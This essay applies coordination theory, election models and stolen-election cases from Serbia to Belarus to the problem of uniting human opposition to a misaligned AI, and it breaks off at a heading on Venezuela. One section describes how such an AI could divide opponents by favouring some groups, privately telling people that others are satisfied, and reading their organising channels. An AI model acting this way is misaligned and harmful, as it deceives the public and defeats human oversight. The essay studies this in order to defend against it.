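# Focal events that could coordinate human opposition to a misaligned AI

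## What is a focal event, and why might opposition to an AI need one?

A focal event lets many people act together because each knows that the others have seen it and expects them to respond. It can be an election, a disaster, or a date that everyone has known about for a year. The idea belongs to the study of coordination problems, in which each person would act if enough others did, but not alone.

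Opposition to an AI could become such a situation. A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and the public did not intend and would reject. Suppose one is widely used and works against the people around it, and most of them want to stop it. An engineer who refuses to keep it running will probably lose the job, and a colleague will keep it running instead. A company that switches it off loses income while its competitors keep theirs, and a government that bans it alone puts itself at a similar disadvantage to other governments. Anyone who acts alone makes a sacrifice without stopping the AI, so everybody waits.

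Opposing a misaligned AI requires coordination when the system runs across many firms and countries, or when the people who can turn it off won't do so until many others press them. If a single company ran the system on its own machines and could still turn it off, that company could act without anyone else, though it would need the resolve to do so.

Much of the hope for breaking such a deadlock rests on a warning shot, an AI incident that falls short of irreversible catastrophe but that people take as a sign of a larger danger. Whether an incident could unite the waiting parties depends on what stops them from acting together. Economists and political scientists studied that question long before anyone asked it about AI, mostly by thinking about strangers, ceremonies and revolutions.

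### Focal points, common knowledge and hidden discontent

The American economist Thomas Schelling introduced the focal point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). It is an option, date or rule that people expect others to choose because it stands out to everyone. The blog post *Focal points and the power of implicit shared salience* (2025) reproduces one of his examples, in which a man loses his wife in a department store and they have not agreed where to meet. In another, two people must meet in New York without having arranged a place or time. The American Economic Association recounts that people said they would wait under the clock in Grand Central Station at noon. Econlib's *Thomas Schelling* describes a game in which two players win a reward if they name the same positive whole number. Both typically say 1, although any matching number would earn the same reward, because each expects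 the other to think of it. According to the American Economic Association, economists afterwards did little with the idea, partly because it looked to them more like a sociological mystery than something they could analyse. The theory is limited because it gives no formula for which option will stand out in a new situation.

People must also know that others are looking at the same thing. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, used this concept to explain public ceremonies and Super Bowl advertising. Chwe argued that because each person wants to take part only if others do, people who want to act as a group must know what the others know, as well as the facts themselves. The article *From weddings to football the value of communal activities* illustrates this with a presidential inauguration.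 Everyone watching knows that everyone else is watching, and so knows whom the others now regard as president, which matters more than the words of the ceremony. Chwe applies the same reasoning to both insurgencies and governments.

The economist Timur Kuran added that people misjudge one another because they hide their views. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) argues that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition seems weak, which he called preference falsification. This makes the opposition look weaker still. A government that appears unshakeable can then lose its support when an event, unimportant in itself, makes the opposition seem slightly larger. His later article on Eastern Europe in 1989, *Now out of Never*, argues that people who suppressed their antipathy misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising. In an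 interview with Persuasion, he recalled that Lenin told an audience only weeks before the February Revolution of 1917 that he would never see the great revolution. The theory explains surprises better than it predicts them, because a discontented public can be as silent as a contented one. An observer could therefore learn little from people's quiet acceptance of an AI.

### A hundred people

In a simple example, 100 people all want to stop the same AI, and 60 must join for the effort to succeed. Each person who joins gains 3 if it succeeds and loses 2 if it fails, while anyone who stays home gets 0. If a person thinks the chance of success is p, the expected value of joining is 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2, which is zero at p = 0.4. A person therefore joins only if they think success is at least 40% likely.

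If nobody else joins, a person who joins is certain to fail and loses 2. Staying at home is better for each of the 100 people, so "nobody joins" is stable. If the other 99 join, success is certain, and joining brings 3 while staying at home brings 0, so "everybody joins" is also stable. The same people with the same payoffs can reach either outcome, depending on what each expects the others to do.

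A small shift in those expectations can change a person's decision. Suppose the person thinks each of the other 99 has a 50% chance of joining, independently of the rest. The chance that the required 59 or more join is then about 4%. If each has a 65% chance of joining, the chance of success rises to about 89%. The person switches from staying home to joining when the chance that each other person joins reaches roughly 58%.

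Now suppose proof emerges that the AI has deceived its operators. In one version, each of the 100 people receives the proof in a sealed letter that mentions no other recipient. If it alarms them so much that taking part in a success is now worth 8 instead of 3, the chance of success they require falls from 40% to 20%. But nobody has learned anything about the other 99, so a person who gave each of them even odds of joining still puts the chance of success at 4%. All 100 stay at home, even though they are all convinced of the deception.

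In the other version, the only change is that someone reads the letter aloud in a hall where all 100 are sitting. Each listener now knows that the others have become readier to act, and that the others know this about everyone else. Each therefore has a reason to raise their estimate for each of the others, and a rise from 50% to 65% is more than enough. "Nobody joins" is still a stable outcome, though, because a listener who expects everyone else to go home does best by going home too. A public signal, which is information that all parties receive and know the others have received, makes joint action possible but not certain.

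The example also overstates the case for focal events in one respect, because only those who join receive the 3. Stopping a misaligned AI would benefit people who stayed at home too. If they received the full benefit, a person would gain by joining only if their own arrival turned failure into success, and in a crowd of 100 nobody could count on that. Shared attention alone does not solve this free-rider problem. The example fits best when people gain something from taking part itself, such as self-respect, standing among colleagues, or a say in what happens afterwards.

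### How an opponent divides the groups

A real AI opponent would take actions of its own, which the discussion so far has left out. Political science has a model of this kind of opponent. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) asked what makes rulers respect citizens' rights. He argued that limits on rulers must be self-enforcing, meaning that officials keep to them when it is in their own interest. He treated policing rulers as a coordination problem among citizens, which is hard to solve because their positions differ.

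*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) assigns payoffs to a version of Weingast's game. A ruler faces two groups, A and B. When an attack on a group succeeds, the group loses 6, the ruler gains 3, and the remaining 3 is destroyed. If the ruler attacks only one group, it gives 1 of its 3 to the other. An attack fails only if both groups challenge it, and a group that challenges loses something whether or not the challenge works. If we set that loss at 1 to keep the arithmetic simple, the groups' gains and losses, relative to being left alone, are as follows:

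| What the groups do | Ruler attacks both | Ruler attacks A and pays B |
|---|---|---|
| Both challenge | A −1, B −1 | A −1, B −1 |
| Only A challenges | A −7, B −6 | A −7, B +1 |
| Only B challenges | A −6, B −7 | A −6, B 0 |
| Neither challenges | A −6, B −6 | A −6, B +1 |

An attack on both groups reproduces the problem of the hundred people. Each group prefers to challenge if the other challenges and to submit if the other submits, so resistance and surrender are both stable. If the ruler attacks only A, B is better off staying out, whatever A does. B gets +1 instead of −1 if A challenges, and +1 instead of 0 if A does not. A can work this out, so it submits. The bribe is not necessary in a single round, because without it B would still stay out, getting 0 instead of −1. A ruler who harms one group at a time therefore faces no joint resistance, even from groups that would have fought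 an attack on both.

Weingast's remedy was repetition: if the groups expect to face the ruler repeatedly, B has a reason to help A now so that A will help B later. Cason and Mui pointed out that the ruler can also use the history of past rounds. If the ruler attacks A and pays B, but B challenges anyway, the ruler can attack B and pay A in the next round. Unless A returns the favour, B has gained nothing by helping and has become the next victim. Leaders in their laboratory experiment did target beneficiaries who had earlier sided with the victim. Repetition reduced divide-and-conquer, but leaders still chose it at least half the time. Beneficiaries resisted significantly more often when the experimenters reshuffled the groups' labels every round, so that the leader could not tell who had challenged before.

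A beneficiary who cares only about its own payoff will never challenge, and no public event can change that. Some people, however, dislike seeing a ruler prey on others enough to give up some of their own payoff to stop it, provided they expect the victim to fight as well. If enough beneficiaries are like this, resistance becomes a stable outcome again, alongside universal submission. The remaining problem is coordination, which communication can help with. In Cason and Mui's first experiment on the game, *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* (2007), the two responders could exchange non-binding messages about what they meant to do. The share of cases in which the leader attacked nobody rose from 7% to between 25% and 37%, depending on whether the messages came before or after the leader's decision. Free conversation helped far more than a bare signal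 of intent, and *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015) found that it raised successful joint resistance from 15% to 58%. The pattern does not seem to depend on individuals playing the roles, since Cason and Mui found the same rates of attack and resistance in a repeated game where a group made every decision.

These are small games with a payoff table that everyone can read, and a real public has no such table. But one worrying result from 2007 carries over well to a real public. When leaders could see the responders' messages, the responders wrote different messages, and the leaders used them to choose whom to attack.

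A misaligned AI could act as the ruler does, with tools that few rulers have had. It could reward some groups with income, medical help or excellent service and leave the burdens to others, so that each favoured group had something to lose by objecting. An AI that talks with millions of people separately could also tell each of them that the rest are satisfied, or that protest has no support, without anyone hearing what it told the others. In the example of the hundred people, keeping each person's estimate of the others at 50% would be enough, even if the AI persuaded no one that it was harmless. If people organised their resistance through channels that the AI could read, it would be in the same position as the leaders who saw the messages.

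An opponent can divide harm over time as well as across groups, taking something in steps that are each too small to be worth resisting (salami tactics).

### Three jobs an event can do

An event that breaks up this pattern can help in three ways, and it may manage one of them without the others.

An event can change what people believe about the AI. In the example, this changes the payoffs, and therefore how likely success must be before a person will join. The sealed letter thoroughly changed people's beliefs, but nobody acted.

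A focal event can show people what others believe. This raises their estimate of how many others will take part, even if the event reveals nothing new about the AI. A petition with a surprising number of signatures could be enough, as could the resignation of someone everybody thought was loyal. The trivial events that precede large revolutions in Kuran's account work this way.

A focal event can also settle when and how to act. Suppose that 80 of the 100 are ready and each knows the others are, but half of them strike on Monday and the other half march on Thursday. Each effort draws 40 people but needs 60, so both fail. A focal point in Schelling's sense would help them more than any further evidence, even if the date it supplied were arbitrary.

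A stolen election, in which the rulers openly falsify or annul the result after the opposition has won, can do all three jobs within a few days. With an AI, settling how to act may be the hardest of the three. People protesting a stolen election know whom they want removed and can gather outside the presidential palace. People who feared an AI running in dozens of countries would have to agree on whether to stop using it, cut its power or press their legislatures, and they have no established custom yet for predicting which of these the others will choose.

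## How does an election bring a divided opposition together?

A leader who steals an election has usually wronged the same people for years. Officials demand bribes, ministers take public money and the police ignore people's rights. Nearly everyone would be better off if this stopped, but most people put up with it. The political scientist Tucker (2007), in *Enough! Electoral Fraud, Collective Action Problems, and Post-Communist Colored Revolutions*, argued that the same people sometimes protest in large numbers over a falsified vote count because they weigh the risks of protesting against the chance of success, and electoral fraud changes both.

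### Why fraud differs from everyday abuse

Someone who refuses to pay a bribe faces the policeman alone. The policeman may give up, or he may take the person to the station and demand a larger bribe for their release. An entrepreneur who won't pay the fire inspectors may never get to open her restaurant. The punishment falls on the person who refused, and even if the refusal succeeds, only one bribe goes unpaid and the state carries on as before.

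Fraud that changes the winner affects the whole country at once. Anyone who protests against it will be one of many, and so is less likely to be punished. A successful protest would also achieve much more, because overturning the result removes the leader. Overturning fraud that only padded a winning margin would not do this, and Tucker restricted his argument to cases where an honest count would probably bring different people to power.

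An election also has a deadline, since the dispute generally has to end before the declared winners take office. Someone who would rather let others protest knows that the chance will be gone if too few people turn out in the next few weeks. Tucker added that foreign observers and journalists make the government less likely to shoot, especially if it held the election to look legitimate abroad. If the opposition parties have agreed on one candidate, citizens hear a single set of instructions.

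Tucker conceded that none of this fully solves the free-rider problem. Once 100,000 people are on the street, the next person might still prefer to stay warm at home. He claimed only that everyone is more likely to protest then than at any other time, and did not try to explain which protests succeed.

He also warned against assuming that the crowd admires the defeated candidate. People who agree only that the leader must not get away with stealing the election can protest together, and the candidate they bring to power may lose their support within months. An election can therefore get a divided opposition to act together without resolving its disagreements.

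### What changes for citizens, activists and the regime

Tucker focused on ordinary citizens. In *More than Just the Final Straw*, Thompson and Kuntz (2005) traced how a stolen election affects three groups and argued that each group's reaction encourages the others.

In Kuran's terms, an election makes hidden preferences public, and people who thought they were alone in disliking the regime discover that they belong to a majority. The defeat also damages the leader's reputation as an unbeatable tactician. If the leader then steals the election, all those voters suffer the same injury, and their disappointment is sharper than after most abuses because they had begun to hope for change during the campaign. Thompson and Kuntz describe a community of millions of "robbed voters", many of whom feel a moral duty to protest. They argue that this sense of duty can outweigh the temptation to stay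 home and let others protest.

By election day, opposition activists have already done much of the work that an uprising requires. To compete, they have had to form a coalition, choose a candidate and send volunteers door to door. They have often also recruited observers to produce an independent count. If the regime falsifies the result, the observers can show it, and the activists can use the same network to organise protests. Such an alliance would be much harder to build for a revolution, because moderate parties usually prefer to work within the system. An upcoming election pushes opposition parties to unite months before anyone knows that they will need to protest.

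Members of the regime begin to change sides. Some are ashamed because they had told themselves that they served something like a democracy. More of them, according to Thompson and Kuntz, calculate that the leader is now weak, that another centre of power has appeared, and that it is better to leave early than late. Defections among officers and officials reduce the regime's ability to use force and make citizens who see them more willing to protest. People who had been plotting to replace the leader with another strongman find this difficult, because somebody else now holds a popular mandate.

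The leader controls the official figures, so citizens can learn how many of them oppose the leader only from other sources. Observers' counts, exit polls and ordinary conversation all help. *Elections, Protest, and Regime Dynamics*, a study of Russian politics, recounts how Muscovites talked to one another in 2011 and found that nobody they knew had voted for the party that had just won a majority.

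### A model of the leader's choice

These accounts give several reasons for people to protest at once, which makes it hard to tell how much the vote count contributes. Little, Tucker and LaGatta (2013), in *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power*, isolated it by building a model in which the election does nothing except provide information. Events happen in this order:

1. The leader has some average popularity, which nobody knows exactly.
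2. Each citizen knows only their own opinion of the leader, which may lie above or below the average. Someone who dislikes the leader takes this as a sign that others may too.
3. Everyone sees the election result, which equals the leader's popularity plus some random error.
4. The leader steps down or stays.
5. If the leader stays, each citizen decides whether to protest without knowing what the others will do.
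6. The leader sees the size of the protest and has a second chance to step down.

In these steps, the election result matters only because it affects what people expect of one another, so the leader can stay in office after getting 5% of the vote or leave after getting 95%.

Some citizens dislike the leader so strongly that they will protest even if they are sure to fail, because they value expressing their opinion. Others won't protest even if success is certain, because they like the leader or dislike the leader only mildly. The moderates between these groups will join if they think the protest is likely enough to succeed.

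Suppose that citizens' opinions of the leader follow a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, with zero meaning indifference. Citizens below −1 always protest, those above −0.25 never do, and moderates are those in between. The leader's vote share is the share of citizens above zero. For now, suppose also that the count is exact.

The leader's payoff is 1 for staying in office undisturbed and 0.76 for stepping down at once. A protest lowers the payoff for staying by the share of citizens who join it, and lowers the payoff for stepping down after the protest by a fifth as much. If 20% protest, the leader gets 0.80 for staying and 0.72 for leaving, so the leader stays. If 40% protest, the leader gets 0.60 for staying and 0.68 for leaving, so the leader steps down. The two payoffs are equal when 30% protest.

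| Leader's vote | Protesters if moderates stay at home | Protesters if moderates join | What can happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 37% | 66% | The protest succeeds |
| 48% | 17% | 42% | Either |
| 52% | 15% | 38% | Either |
| 70% | 6% | 22% | The protest fails |

After a 25% result, everyone can work out that the committed opponents will succeed by themselves, so the moderates join them. After a 70% result, the protest would fail even if every moderate came, so they all stay home. For any result between about 32% and 61%, the moderates are like the hundred people in the earlier example. Joining and staying home are both stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what the moderates expect of one another.

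### How the 50% rule chooses an outcome

The rows for 48% and 52% are almost the same, so the citizens' opinions don't explain why a leader should fall after one result and survive the other. The electoral law does, because everyone knows that a candidate with less than half the vote has lost. If citizens expect one another to protest when a leader with 48% refuses to go, and to stay at home when the leader has 52%, they will be right in both cases.

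A leader with 48% of the vote therefore expects 42% of citizens to protest. Staying would be worth 0.58 to the leader, leaving after the protest about 0.68, and leaving at once 0.76, so the leader leaves at once and nobody has to protest. A leader with 52% expects only the committed 15% to protest, which makes staying worth 0.85, so the leader stays.

The 50% rule is a focal point in Schelling's sense. In this example, citizens could in principle enforce a 55% rule just as well, or even coordinate on some irrelevant public event, but Little and colleagues argue that a majority is more natural to coordinate on. If protesting becomes somewhat more dangerous, the range of results that allow both outcomes shifts, but the rule still holds as long as 50% stays inside the range. If the danger grows so much that the moderates would stay at home after any result near 50%, a losing leader can ignore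 the law.

### Why the result must be informative

So far the count has been exact. Suppose instead that the result typically misses the leader's true support by some number of points, and that citizens have no other public information about it. In the same example, the range of results that allow both outcomes then shrinks:

| Typical error near an even split | Results that allow both outcomes |
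|---|---|
| None | 32% to 61% |
| 4 points | 42% to 56% |
| 8 points | 50.4% to 55.8% |
| 13 points or more | None |

With an error of 8 points, 50% is already outside the range, and the electoral law no longer describes what people will do at every result. A moderate who sees an unreliable 48% cannot tell whether the leader's true support is 40% or 56%, so they use their own opinion to guess what others think. Moderates with different opinions then reach different conclusions, and they can no longer all switch from staying at home to protesting because of one number.

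The leader may still fall after a bad result, but how bad it has to be depends on how difficult or dangerous it is to protest and on the leader's earlier reputation. The threshold would be 50% only by coincidence. Little and colleagues call this semi-democratic turnover. The leader also has a reason to wait, because the size of the protest is hard to foresee. People then have to actually protest, whereas under a well-enforced rule the prospect of protest is usually enough to make the leader step down.

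Fraud matters in this model because people don't know exactly how much it inflated the result, which makes the result harder to interpret. If everyone knew that officials would add exactly 10 points, an announced 58% would be as informative as an honest 48%. In an extension in the January 2013 draft, Little and colleagues add a public report on the extent of the fraud, like those that election monitors or journalists produce. A report of heavier fraud increases protest, because people infer that the leader is less popular than the announced figure suggests. A sufficiently precise report can also make the electoral rule enforceable again.

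The model leaves out anger at being cheated, which is central to Thompson and Kuntz's account. It therefore shows that information alone could bring a crowd together, but not how much outrage adds in a real crowd.

*Electoral Integrity, the Concession of Power, and the Disciplining Role of Protests* (Duley and Gai, 2024) extends the model to citizens who doubt the electoral process. When a citizen's opinion is far from the announced result, she attributes the gap to a flaw in the process. She then has little idea how her opinion compares with other people's, so she cannot predict how many will protest. Duley and Gai offer this as a reason why electoral rules in advanced democracies are less resilient than the earlier model implied. On this reasoning, a losing leader could stay in power by persuading enough people that nobody can trust the count, without persuading them that he won.

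### Why polarisation weakens the rule

The January draft also shows that citizens can enforce an electoral rule more easily when they are not too polarised. Polarisation here means that people's feelings for or against the leader matter a lot to them compared with the costs and risks of protesting. The more those feelings matter, the fewer people decide whether to protest based on what others will do.

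If these feelings count twice as much in the example and the count is exact again, citizens below −0.5 always protest and those above −0.125 never do. At an even split, the moderates fall from 24% of citizens to 14%, while the committed protesters rise from 16% to 31%. Both outcomes are now possible only for results between about 51% and 66%. If a leader honestly wins 50.5%, there are enough committed protesters to succeed by themselves, so the moderates join them and the leader falls. The losing side could overturn a fair result, and agreeing on the 50% rule would not prevent it. Little and colleagues prove that if the count is also inexact, enough polarisation removes the overlap, so that each result allows only one outcome.

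### Why losers usually leave without a protest

The political scientist James Fearon (2011) argued in *Self-Enforcing Democracy* that citizens need elections to make their threat of revolt credible. He was explaining why citizens need elections at all, if a threat strong enough to make leaders hold elections and obey the results could apparently also be used to demand good government directly.

In the version Fearon set out in 2006, a leader divides a fixed sum among many citizens and keeps the rest. The leader falls if enough citizens protest, but each citizen sees only their own share, so someone who receives nothing cannot tell whether the leader has also cheated others. Fearon proves that if nobody notices a protest until several people join it, citizens receive nothing in any stable outcome without protest. The leader has no reason to share because no citizen can alert the others by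 protesting alone.

An election calendar gives a divided opposition a way to act together. Everyone knows when the next vote is due, so everyone notices if the leader cancels it or rigs it blatantly. The vote then combines what millions of people know separately about how the leader has treated them. Citizens can threaten to revolt if the leader refuses to hold the vote or to leave after losing it, and they won't have to carry out the threat if the leader believes it.

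Elections also spare citizens some unnecessary revolts. In another version of the model, good policy sometimes produces bad results through bad luck, and citizens cannot tell bad luck from theft. If bad luck strikes one year in ten, they must revolt about one year in ten even against an honest leader, because a leader who could blame every bad year on luck would steal. With elections, they can vote the leader out in those years instead of revolting.

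Fearon suggested that individuals might join the revolt to protect a collective reputation, because if citizens fail to act once, future leaders will conclude that they never will and give them nothing. He doubted that this would motivate individuals in a large population, where nobody would notice one person staying at home. The explanation is more plausible for unions, parties and other groups that can already organise their members. He also noted that a very large protest may become safe, and even enjoyable, to join.

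The threat of protest may not persuade a losing party that controls the army to leave office, since it may prefer to fight. Fearon argued that such a party is more willing to leave if it has a fair chance of winning a later election, although voters then have less control over the politicians they elect. He also thought that subtle fraud could weaken the threat, because people who disagree about whether the election was stolen again lack a shared signal for when to protest.

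### Six features of an election that help people act together

In an election, the law usually sets the date, the question voters decide and the method of counting. The opposition builds its organisation over the months of the campaign, and a leader who refuses to accept defeat gives people a shared grievance. Other kinds of events that could unite a divided public can be compared with an election on these points.

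| Feature | How an election provides it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| A known date | Everyone knows when voting takes place and when the winners take office | People wait for someone else to choose the moment |
| One question | Voters decide whether the leader stays or goes | People with different complaints make different demands |
| A count all can see | Officials publish a result, and observers can check it | People cannot estimate how many others would join them |
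| An injury shared by many | A theft robs every opposition voter at the same time | The leader can harm a few people while the rest look away |
| An organisation already in place | The opposition has a candidate, a coalition and volunteers | Willing people have nobody to call them together |
| An obvious next action | Protesters gather in the capital and demand that the leader accept the result | People who are ready to act do different things and fail separately |

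## When have elections united oppositions, and when have they failed?

The Yugoslav presidential election of September 2000 had all six of these features, and Slobodan Milošević conceded defeat less than two weeks later. He had dominated Serbia for more than a decade and survived street protests, sanctions and a lost war.

### Serbia in 2000

Milošević's term ran until 2001, but in July 2000 he changed the constitution so that the public would elect the president directly, and he called an early election for 24 September. He was counting on the opposition, which had quarrelled for ten years, to stay divided.

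Eighteen parties formed the Democratic Opposition of Serbia and agreed on one candidate. Zoran Đinđić, who had led the previous year's protests, stood aside for Vojislav Koštunica, although the two men had long been hostile to each other. According to Thompson and Kuntz, Đinđić realised that Koštunica, a nationalist whom people regarded as honest, had a much better chance of winning. One large opposition party still ran its own candidate. A youth movement called Otpor ("Resistance") spread the slogan "He's finished" around the country and urged people to vote.

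The opposition expected fraud and organised a parallel vote count, in which observers added up the results from individual polling stations. This count gave Koštunica more than 50%, enough to win outright. The electoral commission gave him about 49% and Milošević about 39%, and ordered a second round. The opposition refused to take part, because doing so would have conceded that Koštunica had not already won.

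Miners at Kolubara, which supplied the coal for much of Serbia's electricity, went on strike, and the opposition called people to Belgrade for 5 October. Hundreds of thousands came, many in convoys from provincial towns that the opposition already governed. They took over the parliament and the state television building. Đinđić had met beforehand with the commander of a special police unit, who assured him that the unit would not attack the crowd, and most of the police did not shoot. Milošević conceded the next day.

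### The Philippines, Georgia and Ukraine

In the Philippines, Ferdinand Marcos called a snap election for February 1986, and rival opposition groups united behind Corazon Aquino, the widow of a murdered opposition leader. The official count made Marcos the winner, but a volunteer count put Aquino ahead. Two weeks after the vote, the defence minister and a senior general rebelled, huge crowds gathered to protect them, and Marcos fled. Some rebel officers had wanted a military government, but according to Thompson and Kuntz, they depended too much on Aquino to set one up.

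Georgia's opposition was less united, and several blocs competed in the parliamentary election of November 2003. A parallel count put Mikheil Saakashvili's party first, but the official results gave first place to the bloc supporting President Eduard Shevardnadze. Three weeks after the vote, protesters entered the parliament and Shevardnadze resigned. The crowds were much smaller than Belgrade's. Serbian activists had advised the Georgian opposition, and a television channel had repeatedly shown a documentary about Milošević's fall. As a result, many Georgians had already seen what protesters could achieve after a stolen election.

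In Ukraine a year later, the electoral commission declared Viktor Yanukovych the winner of a run-off, although exit polls had put Viktor Yushchenko ahead. Crowds occupied the centre of Kyiv for weeks. The Supreme Court annulled the result and ordered a new vote, which Yushchenko won.

### How often do elections bring autocrats down?

These four cases are famous because the protesters won. *Autocratic Elections* (Knutsen, Nygård and Wig, 2016) covers 259 autocratic regimes in 115 countries between 1946 and 2008. It counts a regime breakdown whenever a different ruling group took over, whether or not democracy followed.

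Years with an election for the head of government or state made up 10% of the nearly 4,000 years of autocratic rule in the data but contained 35% of the 199 breakdowns. These figures imply that regimes broke down in about 18% of those years and just under 4% of the others.

Some of this difference could arise because failing regimes call elections. Argentina's generals, for example, arranged an election after defeat in the Falklands War had already doomed their regime. Knutsen and colleagues tried to remove this effect by using the spread of elections among other countries to predict when a given country would hold one. The increase in risk remained, as it did when they recoded the cases in which the ruler had already decided not to run.

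In a version of the model with income, economic growth, army size and other factors set at their averages, the risk of breakdown is slightly above 4% in an election year and falls to about a third of that after seven years. *You'd think dictators would avoid elections. Here's why they don't* (Wig, Nygård and Knutsen, 2017), a summary for general readers, puts the risk in an election year at about five times the risk two to five years after the last election. Most autocrats still survive their elections. Weaker evidence suggests that elections make them safer in the long run, because rulers learn where their opponents live and whom to buy off.

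The figures also count breakdowns caused by coups together with those caused by protests. An election helps officers plotting against a ruler as well as citizens who want to protest, because the officers can take a poor result for the ruler as a sign that the public may welcome a coup. The study therefore supports the claim that elections are dangerous for autocrats, but it doesn't show how many of the breakdowns came from people uniting in protest.

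### Does the opposition have to unite first?

Howard and Roessler (2006), in *Liberalizing Electoral Outcomes in Competitive Authoritarian Regimes*, studied countries where elections are real contests but the government uses intimidation and fraud to win them, and asked when such an election produces a considerably less authoritarian government. After a statistical comparison across countries and a case study of Kenya, they singled out opposition leaders' decision to form a coalition. Kenya's president Daniel arap Moi kept power in 1992 with only 37% of the vote because his opponents were divided. In 2002 a united opposition defeated his party, although Moi was no longer on the ballot.

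Coalitions may form because the ruler is already weak, and so get credit for victories that would have happened without them. *Opposition Coalitions and Democratization by Election* (Wahman, 2012) found evidence of this in 251 authoritarian elections in 86 countries. Opposition parties were more likely to join forces when they had a realistic chance of winning. The paper also found that coalitions helped democracy mainly by winning the election, and that the benefit was short-lived.

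Samet (2024) argued in *When you come at the king* that a coalition that nearly wins can leave its supporters worse off. Both citizens and the ruler learn from the result how many people oppose the ruler. *A Dangerous Dilemma for Strong Oppositions Under Authoritarianism*, a summary from CDDRL, a Stanford research centre, gives the figures. Samet examined 286 elections between 1990 and 2022 in countries where the same leader or party had ruled for at least ten years. Only 28 changed who governed. Coalitions won a median of 36% of the vote, against 13% for single opposition parties. Where the ruler survived, a moderately strong opposition vote tended to precede some democratic improvement, but democracy declined sharply as that vote approached 50%. The opposition vote was less strongly linked to repression and electoral fraud specifically.

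In Cambodia, the two largest opposition parties merged before the 2013 election and won around 45% of the vote. Their supporters protested against alleged fraud, and the prime minister, Hun Sen, responded first with violence and then with concessions, including a reform of the election commission. After the opposition did well again in the 2017 local elections, the government arrested or exiled opposition leaders and dissolved their party, so Hun Sen's side faced no serious opponent in the 2018 election.

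### What happened in Hungary in April 2026?

On 12 April 2026, Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Viktor Orbán's Fidesz, which had governed Hungary since 2010. AllMind's *Hungary’s Lessons for Trump’s Opponents* reports that Tisza won a parliamentary supermajority, large enough to reverse Orbán's constitutional changes.

A broad alliance had failed to unseat Fidesz four years earlier. After opposition pacts won Budapest and most provincial cities in the 2019 local elections, the parties formed a national alliance, United for Hungary. IntelliNews' *The view from Mitteleuropa* recounts that the alliance chose its joint candidate for prime minister in open primaries, which aroused considerable enthusiasm. Fidesz still beat the alliance heavily in the 2022 election.

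*Why Oppositions Lose Together and Win Alone* (2026) argues from this reversal that an opposition needs one credible party more than it needs a wide coalition. The essay also cites Turkey, where a broad front lost the 2023 national elections and the largest opposition party, running alone, won major local elections the following year. It disputes the view, which Carnegie Endowment (2024) had found persuasive, that broad pre-election alliances are the best way to defeat leaders who are eroding democracy.

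Two countries are too few to settle this, and a local election differs from a national one. But United for Hungary lost despite having a known date and a single candidate, so putting one name on the ballot is not enough if too few voters want that candidate to govern. In 2026 voters with different views could gather behind the strongest challenger without waiting for a dozen party leaders to agree. The election date helped because everyone had to choose on the same day. Another reason for the win, according to AllMind's summary, was a campaign about corruption, inflation and the quality of government. The opposition won on the official count, so the election does not show whether Hungarians would have defended their victory if it had been stolen.

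### Belarus in 2020

Belarusians tried to defend a presidential election in August 2020. Alexander Lukashenko had ruled the country for 26 years by then, and in 2001 he had promised not to "sit things out in a bunker like Milosevic". *How to Compete in Unfair Elections* (Batura 2022) describes how the opposition still turned the election into the largest challenge he had faced.

The traditional parties had failed to agree on a candidate and called for a boycott. Three outsiders then entered the race: a popular video blogger, a former official and a former banker. The authorities jailed the blogger, Siarhei Tsikhanouski, and refused to register the other two, but let Tsikhanouski's wife, Sviatlana, stand. All three campaigns united behind her. She promised little except new, fair elections and the release of political prisoners. Her second rally in Minsk drew up to 70,000 people. Signature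 drives had already produced long queues in public squares, where people could legally show that they opposed the president.

Software engineers built Golos ("voice" or "vote"), a platform where voters could report their vote and send a photograph of their ballot. More than a million people registered. The official result gave Lukashenko 80% and Tsikhanouskaya 10%. In Minsk alone, Golos recorded 320,935 votes for her, while the authorities reported 126,861. The official count therefore left out at least 194,000 of her votes in that city, even if all her supporters there had used the platform.

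On 16 August, between 200,000 and 500,000 people protested in Minsk. The protests continued for months but had ended by January 2021, and Lukashenko stayed in power. Police had beaten protesters and arrested more than 35,000 people, the security forces had remained loyal, and Russia had supported him throughout. Batura argues that the campaign still taught Belarusians that they were a majority and created lasting networks among them. But Lukashenko also learned from it, and afterwards punished even small signs of dissent, such as wearing red and white.

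### Did people protest because their own votes were stolen?

*Vote Stealing and Mass Protests in an Authoritarian Regime* (Fedaseyeu, Matsusaka and Yu, 2024) combines the Golos records with anonymous location data from mobile phones in Minsk to estimate how much anger adds to a protest.

They first measured the theft in each precinct. If Golos users in a precinct reported 500 votes for Tsikhanouskaya and the local commission posted 215, then at least 285 votes, or 57%, had been stolen. The true share could be higher, because not all of her voters used Golos. Of the 363 precincts that posted results, 80% showed verifiable theft, and the typical share stolen in those precincts was also 57%. Many other precincts broke the law by posting nothing.

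Next they used location data from before the election to assign each phone to the precinct where it usually was at night. They counted its owner as a protester if the phone appeared within a kilometre of the gathering point, or within 100 metres of a march route, during one of seven weekend protests. The sample contained 45,837 people.

People from precincts with the typical amount of vote theft were more likely to protest than people from precincts with none. Fedaseyeu and colleagues say they were more than twice as likely, but most of their separate estimates are between 1.3 and 1.8 times. One estimate is 5.4 times, but the coefficient it is based on implies about 1.4.

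The authorities might simply have stolen more votes where people were already angrier. Three checks count against this:

- The difference remained when they compared neighbouring precincts, which are typically only about 290 metres across.
- It shrank but mostly remained when they allowed for the number of opposition votes in each precinct.
- Precincts with more theft had not sent more people to opposition rallies before the election.

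They also looked at who was at the protest sites two days after each protest. Theft did not predict those visits, so they are unlikely to have mistaken commuters for protesters.

About 1% of the sample appeared at a protest, while media estimates put participation at 10 to 20%, so the phone data missed most of the protesters. The precincts where votes were stolen also weren't chosen at random, as they would be in an experiment. Everyone in Minsk had heard the same national result, and some people protested even though their own precinct had counted honestly. The study therefore measures how much more people protested when votes were also stolen in their own precinct. That increase, of a third to four-fifths, is substantial, but it doesn't show how many people would have protested if the national result had been honest.

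### Venezuela in 2024

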